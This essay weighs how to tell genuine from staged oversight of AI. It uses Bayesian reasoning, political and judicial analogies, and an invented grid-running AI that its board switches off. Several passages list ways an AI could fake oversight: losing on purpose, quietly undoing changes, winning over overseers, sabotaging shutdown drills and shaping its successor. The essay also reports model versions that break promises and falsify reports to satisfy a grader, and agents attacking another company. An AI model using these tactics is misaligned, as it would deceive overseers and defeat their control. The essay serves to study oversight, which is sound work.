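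Using another company's AI to read the records might have reduced this problem, but OpenAI would still have set the dates and controlled publication. Even a more independent investigator would have had too much to read in six days.

The investigation partly fits the definition of staged oversight used here, because OpenAI arranged much of the agenda and some of the information. However, a staged inspection normally ends in approval, and this investigation documented hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company. The investigators also told readers what they could not examine. The investigation is therefore good evidence about those few days in July, but hardly any evidence about whether OpenAI's systems are now under control.

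An earlier review had even narrower terms. OpenAI planned to let anyone download its model gpt-oss-120b, and METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of whether criminals could retrain it for dangerous purposes. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned the testing and that it could carry out within 14 business days, so advice not to release the model would have been out of scope. METR made 17 recommendations within those limits.

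METR wants companies to log incidents like the July attack and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would place evaluators inside companies with access similar to that of employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among five principles Amodei suggested, along with compulsory testing and auditing. Such a law would stop companies from sending evaluators home after two days, but the evaluators' independence would still depend on who hired them and who could fire them.

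### Does a good score mean a good model?

Evaluators usually judge a model by how it behaves in tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with the results. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

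To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues set up a conflict between the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained the other on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

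| Version of the model | Documents stated that the grader rewards finishing | Documents stated that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted the results by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. If the late version had cared mainly about what OpenAI's leadership wanted, the results would have gone the other way. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

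The researchers also tried the method on harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on, though on some tasks the rise was small or uncertain. They considered other explanations, such as later versions being better at learning from the documents, but found none that accounted for the change.

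The evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 used had no safety training, so the results don't show how the model OpenAI released would behave. The researchers also had to revise their invented documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no effect in another model would be hard to interpret. Training a model on thousands of documents may also change more than the one belief they describe.

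A model can want a high score without trying to gain power over anyone. The risk is closer to the one in Christiano's story, where systems learned to produce good reports. If a model is honest because it thinks an evaluator rewards honesty, its test results are weak evidence of what it will do when nobody is scoring it. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested.

The study itself depended on OpenAI, because outsiders don't have access to unfinished versions of its models. OpenAI employees co-authored the study despite its unflattering result, so a company's involvement doesn't always bias research in its favor. But another company could refuse to share its unfinished models, and nobody outside would learn whether those models had the same tendency.

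### What companies decide for themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

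Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts agree on much of the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. The accounts disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin's original article, published before OpenAI replied, argued that no single team had the whole picture anymore. Jain may have it, but outsiders can't tell from an organization chart whether she can delay a model that the company wants to release, just as they couldn't have told from the old chart.

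Anthropic took a more visible step on 30 November, when Amodei announced in an essay calling for legislation that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. As quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make the model work and that a thief could copy. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

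Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

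The figures of six weeks and three days can both be right, because the first is the delay to Anthropic's schedule and the second is the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which also depends on Anthropic's smaller experiments and on its competitors. The delay may still be worthwhile if it leads to better security, but it gives the rest of the world little extra time.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that calculation, a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about 126. The delay can exceed the length of one wait because the rule applies to every new model. Researchers keep working with the previous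 model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay.

Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but it is easier to establish who made the decisions. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to start training in November and won't need it in January. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole field, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

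### What can governments demand?

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The warnings might help if companies really do exchange them, but a company could decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for its newest model without breaking its promise.

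American authorities have begun to use powers that don't depend on a company's consent. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can choose its own questions, and a court can punish a company that refuses to answer, whereas METR had to ask OpenAI for records and accept OpenAI's dates.

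The FTC can sometimes stop things too. In a 2021 settlement, it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition software the company had developed from users' pictures. But its investigation concerns unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can more easily act on what a company told its customers than on what an AI did inside a research laboratory.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including about the weeks that METR's investigation left out. A court could also order OpenAI to change its practices.

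Compulsory powers are slow. METR's investigators reached OpenAI 16 days after the last major attack on Hugging Face, while California took four months just to file its lawsuit. Officials also need experts who can understand what they receive, and a company can answer a broad demand with more documents than anyone can read. A government could also use these powers to control an AI company for its own ends.

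### Who has both the facts and the power?

| Overseer | Information | Power to stop an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Official reviewing an AI's decisions | Often only the case file and the AI's output | One decision at a time, or more where the official has a stop button |
| METR at OpenAI | Records that OpenAI supplied and METR partly checked | None |
| A company's safety staff | Inside knowledge | Usually only if executives agree |
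| A company's executives | Inside knowledge, some of it from their own AI systems | Yes |
| Signatories of the Paris Call | Whatever the companies choose to share | None under the Call |
| FTC | Documents and testimony that it can demand | Through a settlement or a court |
| Court in the California case | Evidence that both sides have to disclose | Yes, if California wins |

Of these overseers, only executives have detailed information and can act on it immediately, but they are also the people outsiders most need to check. The FTC and the courts come closest to having both independent information and the power to stop something, but they work slowly, and neither has yet used that power against a leading AI model. METR can investigate but can't act on what it finds, and the Paris Call gives its signatories little power to do either. An official with full legal authority to approve an AI's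 decisions may still have only a formal role, because the AI supplies the facts.

The board in the invented example is better placed than any of them because it can order a shutdown and has figures from inspectors it chose and paid.

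## Which signs separate genuine oversight from staged oversight?

A visitor couldn't tell from minutes, votes and angry speeches whether the board in the invented example genuinely oversaw the AI, because she would see much the same at a board that the AI controlled. She needs evidence that would look different in the two cases.

### How much should one sign change our minds?

A sign of genuine oversight is informative only if it is much more likely to appear when oversight is genuine than when it is staged. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, illustrates this principle with a medical example. A doctor who finds a high temperature can conclude that the patient is ill but not which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause a fever.

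The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the oversight is genuine.

| What the board has done | Chance if genuine | Chance if staged | Likelihood ratio | New confidence that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked minor proposals | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
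| Stopped something the AI valued, and it stayed stopped | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| Never stopped anything the AI valued | 70% | 97% | 0.7 | 42% |

Minor victories for the overseers hardly help distinguish genuine oversight from staged oversight, because a ruler who stages oversight will usually allow some. A lasting defeat on something the AI valued is rare under either kind, but ten times rarer under staged oversight. The third row is a reason to avoid hasty suspicion, since a board that has never stopped anything important may have had no need to.

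The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who initially gave the board only a 10% chance of being genuine would raise that to 53% after the important defeat, not 91%.

If the board has stopped something important, learning that it has also blocked minor proposals should slightly lower our confidence that the oversight is genuine, provided that one manager would have arranged both defeats if the oversight were staged. A manager prepared to give up something it valued would surely let the board win on minor proposals too. Given the important defeat, the minor ones are therefore 100% likely if the oversight is staged and still 90% likely if it is genuine, so they multiply the odds that it is genuine by 0.9. Starting from even odds, the important defeat alone multiplies the odds by 10 and makes us 91% confident, and adding the minor defeats lowers that to 90%. Multiplying by 1.5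 for the minor defeats, as we would if we knew only about them, would wrongly give 94%.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, a guide to weighing evidence about single historical cases, insist on judging each piece of evidence in light of what has already been counted. They admit the numbers are partly arbitrary, but think writing them down helps people find where they disagree. Two visitors might agree on everything except how often a manager would sacrifice something it valued. If one of them puts it at 20% instead of 3%, the important defeat raises her confidence only to 60%.

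Two more of their recommendations apply here. One is to compare specific alternatives, since "not genuine" could mean that an AI manages the board, that a minister does so through the AI, or that the board has drifted into signing whatever it gets. A managed board might still block something every month, which a board that had drifted might never do. The other is to treat a statement as evidence that somebody made it. If an AI reports that it has obeyed an order, it might have written the same report after disobeying.

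### Five signs

Political scientists look for several signs that people can really constrain a government. Each of these signs has a counterpart for an AI, and a capable AI could try to fake any of these counterparts.

| Sign in politics | Counterpart for an AI | How to measure it | How an AI could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler sometimes loses and accepts it | Overseers overrule the AI, and it complies | Count the reversals, and check a year later whether they still hold | Lose on purpose, or comply and quietly undo the change later |
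| Opponents influence reserved matters | Overseers decide whether the AI keeps running, what it controls and how developers train its successor | Sort past decisions by subject, and look for subjects that nobody raises | Pretend to care about something harmless, then give it up |
| Courts rule against the government, and it obeys | An outside body rules against the AI or its owners, and they comply | Follow each ruling to its practical result | Lose cases it wanted to lose, or reach the same result another way |
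| Opponents may organize with one another | Critics, staff and overseers compare evidence without going through the AI | See whether separate complaints ever become a joint demand | Invent groups, or settle with each complainant before they meet |
| Overseers run their own affairs | Overseers control their agenda, budget, appointments and information | Trace who wrote each proposal, who paid and where each figure came from | Win over the people who make these choices, or supply the instruments behind "independent" figures |

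### Defeats that the ruler accepts

In 1991, the political scientist Adam Przeworski described democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections" (quoted by Marx, Pons and Rollet). According to Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, he was puzzled about why the losers go along with the result.

Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, examined about 3,000 elections since 1788. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had an election that led to a peaceful handover between parties. The first change of government took nine elections on average, but the second took only 3.4 and the third 2.3. He argues that once one loser has left office unharmed, the next has less to fear. When he told a Polish Communist reformer that the party would lose a competitive election, the man replied that what mattered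 was "what we would lose".

Genuine oversight may therefore go a long time without showing this sign. Botswana's ruling party won every election after independence in 1966 until it lost badly in 2024. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had confirmed the result, according to *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (Brown and Treadwell, 2025). A year earlier, an observer could have mistaken Botswana for a country where the government couldn't lose.

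The Polish reformer's remark also applies to an AI. An AI that expects its overseers to delete it has more reason to resist than one that expects them to pause it for a month. Overseers could give it less reason to resist by promising to store it instead of deleting it, but its obedience would then be weaker evidence of how it would respond to a permanent shutdown.

Real elections give some idea of how informative a defeat is. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought another term. These incumbents lost 22 of the 54 elections held in democracies (41%) and 8 of the 51 held in autocracies (16%). The likelihood ratio is 2.6, so someone who began with even odds and learned only that the incumbent had lost should be about 72% confident that the country was a democracy,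 well below the 91% in the invented example. However, the autocrats who lost presumably didn't do so on purpose, so their defeats are good evidence that voters could change those particular outcomes, even in an autocracy.

Another approach is to ask whether the ruler could have lost. Hyde and Marinov (2011), in *Which Elections Can Be Lost?*, set three minimum conditions: the government allows some opposition, more than one party is legal, and voters have a choice of candidates. Of nearly 2,400 first-round national elections between 1945 and 2006, more than 500 failed to meet all three. One was Uzbekistan's presidential election of 2000, where the only challenger belonged to the governing party and admitted voting for the president.

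These conditions are better for detecting staged elections than for confirming genuine ones. The incumbents can't lose an election that fails them, but Russia's election of September 2026 would probably pass. An oversight board could apply a similar minimum test to itself by asking whether any member may propose switching off the AI and whether members can choose options the AI didn't draft.

### Influence that stops at a limit

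A count of successful proposals would overstate the power of China's legislatures, because it leaves out what legislators don't propose. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Truex (2016) examined a random selection of proposals from Hainan's provincial congress and found that roughly half seemed to have a tangible influence on policy. But no proposal in the Hainan data called for political reform.

Truex describes this as representation within bounds. Deputies in China's national congress relay their constituents' wishes on many subjects, but not on the policies that keep the Communist Party in power. The Party encourages them to speak up. Deputies who won another term had about 20–50% more proposals on public record than similar deputies who didn't. *Making Autocracy Work* describes one deputy, nicknamed "cannon mouth Zhou", who called for free schooling in the countryside. A 2006 law guaranteed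 nine years of it, and Zhou later took a senior post in his provincial congress. He may have influenced rural schooling, but that isn't evidence that he could have influenced how China chooses its leaders.

The subjects missing from a record like Hainan's may be more useful than anything in it. If an AI's overseers had changed hundreds of its decisions but never discussed its budget for computing power, a visitor could ask them privately whether they had ever wanted to discuss it, and why they hadn't. Truex's surveys suggest that people often know which subjects are off limits. The Chinese citizens surveyed thought a popular policy was more likely to become law than an unpopular one, unless it involved political reform.

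A government can also lose a vote it cares about and then try again. In April 1999 the standing committee of China's national legislature considered a fuel tax that the premier, Zhu Rongji, wanted. The vote was 77 to 6 in favour with 42 abstentions, one short of the 78 needed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Snub for Zhu as fuel tax proposal rejected*. The *Highway Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 1999)* records that the committee approved the change on 31 October. By then the finance minister had told legislators that the government planned to compensate farmers, according to the newspaper's *NPC drives through controversial highway tax amendments*. The committee may have won something for farmers, and governments in democracies also bring back defeated bills. But the April defeat lasted less than seven months, which is why the invented example requires that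 whatever is stopped stays stopped.

By omitting options or answering some questions slowly, an AI might reveal which matters it won't let people decide, as Chinese censors did through their deletions. But it could also lose on purpose over something it doesn't value, so overseers would do better to watch what would help an AI pursue almost any goal, such as staying in operation, controlling machines and money, and influencing how developers train its successor.

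### Rulings that governments obey

Courts look like a better test than legislatures, since a judge can rule against the government whether or not most politicians agree. Researchers who measure judicial independence distinguish autonomy, which means that judges decide cases without undue outside influence, from power, which means that governments also carry out those decisions. Linzer and Staton (2015) try to measure power in *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012*. They argue that autonomy is hard to measure separately, because judges who expect the government to ignore their rulings may decide differently.

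Nobody can observe judicial independence directly, so Linzer and Staton combine eight imperfect indicators into a single score for each of 200 countries, with an estimate of its uncertainty. Most of the indicators rely on experts' judgements. One is the share of a country's money that people keep in banks, on the theory that people use banks when they trust institutions such as courts to protect their property. A comparable indicator for oversight of an AI might be whether technicians report faults to the board, since those who know the system well and expect the board to do nothing will probably keep quiet.

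Linzer and Staton also warn against relying on a single ruling, because leaders sometimes want a court to strike down a law they never liked. Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court did this. According to Moustafa's *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), the government created the court in 1979 largely to convince investors that the state wouldn't seize their property. The court overturned many socialist economic laws, and leaders who wanted to be rid of those laws could say they were only obeying the judges.

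But the court also made rulings the government disliked, expanding freedom of expression and giving opposition parties a way to challenge election laws. It was careful with the government's most important tools. It upheld the emergency courts that tried political opponents, and put off ruling on whether the president could send civilians to military courts. Moustafa calls this "bounded activism", and argues that the government tolerated the court's other rulings because it still had the emergency and military courts. When the court and its allies seemed to be growing too strong in the late 1990s, the government spent about five years weakening them.

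In 2017 the same court ruled that military courts had no jurisdiction over cases about protests. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argued that this apparent victory for the people was really one for the security state. El-Fekki reported in *With military jurisdiction lifted, protest cases to go to State Security Emergency courts* that lawyers expected the cases to go to emergency courts instead, because Egypt was again under a state of emergency. A researcher who only counted rulings against the government would have included this one and missed that many defendants still faced a special court.

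More recently, Egypt's top court struck down a decision by the head of the country's drug authority (Ahram Online, *Egypt top court overturns drug authority's 2023 decision over constitutional violations*, 2026), but it has also upheld contested parts of the terrorism law (Egypt Independent). These cases show why a court's average score across all subjects can mislead, though two cases prove little, since the judges may have been right about the law both times. Bodnaruk (2016) deals with this by scoring courts separately on social, economic and political cases, for 191 countries from 1980 to 2013. An AI's overseers could likewise have one score for billing disputes and another for decisions about the AI itself.

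### Critics who meet and overseers who choose

Staged oversight can survive a lot of criticism if the critics never talk to each other, as when the grid system settled 30,000 complaints one at a time. A joint report from people with no earlier connection is therefore a fairly strong sign of genuine oversight, provided somebody has met them and knows they exist.

It is easier to check on paper who controls the agenda, budget and appointments. But Linzer and Staton distinguish formal protections, such as a fixed budget or rules that make judges hard to remove, from independence in practice. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when the rules changed who chose, paid and checked them. METR's investigators at OpenAI reached their own conclusions, but within dates the company had set.

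Information is the hardest of these to trace. A board could ask of each number in a briefing whether it could have obtained it with the AI switched off. Before August, the board in the example would have answered no for nearly all of them. Afterwards it could answer yes for the switches, but it still depended on the AI for most figures about the power stations.

### What is hardest to fake?

Seeing all five signs is weaker evidence of genuine oversight than it seems, because a manager who fakes one may well fake them all. Suppose each sign has a 90% chance of appearing under genuine oversight and a 30% chance under staged oversight. If the signs appeared independently, seeing all five would multiply the odds that oversight is genuine by 243, raising our confidence from 50% to more than 99%. But if staged oversight shows either all five or none, the chance of seeing all five is 30% under staged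 oversight and 59% under genuine oversight, so our confidence rises only to 66%.

An AI that knew the list of signs would also have more reason to fake them. The 3% in the first table is based on the assumption that an AI rarely gives up something it values just to look obedient. If overseers announced that doing so would earn their trust, an AI might do it much more often. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests noting beside each item of evidence how easily someone could fake it and who would want to. The best signs are those an AI could fake only by giving up much of its power.

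**Overseers are chosen at random.** Suppose the grid AI has won over one adult in five. If it picks the nine board members, all nine can be its supporters. If a clerk draws nine names from the whole population, the chance that five or more are supporters is about 2%. That chance rises to 27% if the AI has won over two adults in five, so random selection protects less as the AI wins over more people. It also doesn't stop the AI from persuading members after the draw. Short terms would help with that but leave members less time to learn how a power grid works.

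One sign of genuine oversight is that overseers have information that doesn't pass through the AI. They can test the AI's reports by creating faults it doesn't expect. For example, technicians might secretly disconnect meters at 20 randomly chosen substations and count how many of these faults appear in the system's next report. The system could still recognize the test, or report broken meters honestly while hiding its own mistakes. A second source of information is most useful when it sometimes contradicts the AI's reports. If they always agree, the AI may be honest, or the second source may depend on the AI without anyone knowing.

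**People use their right to shut the AI down.** An AI can write a false report about a shutdown drill, but it can't easily fake a city running for a week without it. If people switch the AI off for good and society keeps functioning, they had the power to do so, whatever the AI intended. Shorter drills are weaker evidence, because an AI that expects to be switched back on soon loses little by complying. It might also leave equipment in a state that makes the drill go badly, so that people don't want another. A shutdown that looks permanent is also weaker evidence if a copy is running elsewhere, or if the AI has shaped its replacement, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

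Repeated shutdowns would be expensive because a country would have to keep enough skilled workers to run things by hand. It might reasonably settle for a few afternoons without the AI each year and a longer test in one district, but it would then know less about whether it could manage a national shutdown in winter.

### When suspicion does the ruler's work

A movement can't organize anything if it suspects all its members of working for the ruler. From 1956 to 1971, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme against domestic political groups. A Senate committee that investigated it in the 1970s described the "snitch jacket", a method in which agents made a genuine activist look like an informer. The activist's friends then did the damage themselves, so the FBI didn't have to recruit the activist.

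Even without such tricks, hunting for controlled critics can do more harm than good. Suppose 5 of a movement's 100 organizers secretly serve the ruler, and a test for disloyalty catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the honest organizers. Expelling everyone flagged would remove 4 infiltrators and 19 honest organizers, a fifth of the honest total.

Checking what critics say is often better than guessing whom they serve. The twelve payslips were worth following up no matter who had handed them over, because the board could compare them with the claimants' bank records. Likewise, a board that publishes its data and chooses its inspectors by lot can tolerate a few members who secretly favour the AI.

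Suspicion can also become impossible to disprove. Heuer rightly warns in his chapter that a lack of evidence doesn't rule out deception, because a good deception leaves little behind. But he recommends keeping the possibility open only until analysts have disproved it or, at least, searched systematically and found nothing.

By the rules of probability, if an AI's obedience makes us more suspicious of it, its disobedience would have to make us less suspicious. Hardly anyone would accept that, so obedience can't be evidence of deceit, though it may not be evidence of honesty either.

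An honest AI can't easily prove its honesty by accepting correction. Suppose it accepts 99% of corrections, and an AI that is only pretending to be honest accepts 95% because it knows that people can still switch it off. If we start out 50% confident that an AI is honest, watching it accept a correction raises our confidence to only 51%. The two would behave differently if they were sure they could get away with refusing, but it would be reckless to give a powerful AI that chance just to find out. Experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues offer another way to study a model's motives, but the methods are still new.

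For now, overseers can judge their own power more reliably than the AI's sincerity. Oversight is genuine only if people can find out what the AI is doing and switch it off, whether or not the AI is honest. Overseers can therefore insist on independent meters and shutdown drills without accusing the AI of pretending. If the AI is honest, these precautions would sacrifice some efficiency for both the AI and the people it serves. They also couldn't show that the AI would remain obedient if people gave them up.

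### The board votes

In September the board of the invented country votes 5–4 to switch off the system that runs the grid and pays benefits. The system stops within a minute, and technicians take over. Some districts lose power on and off for four days. The retired engineers had predicted three days, and the system had predicted two weeks. Pensions arrive eleven days late.

If the system had controlled the board, it would have had little reason to lose this vote, which took away almost everything it ran. Some critics are still suspicious. One of the engineers had sat on the system's advisory panel, and a claimants' newsletter asks whether he gave the board a low estimate so that the handover would fail and people would beg for the system's return. The board publishes the inspectors' results and the log of power cuts. His estimate was off by one day, but some of the people he marched with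 in the summer have still stopped calling him.

In October the welfare ministry, tired of checking claims by hand, asks a contractor for a smaller AI that would only check claims. The contractor has one ready. The board member who cast the deciding vote asks who wrote its training examples and learns that most came from the old system.
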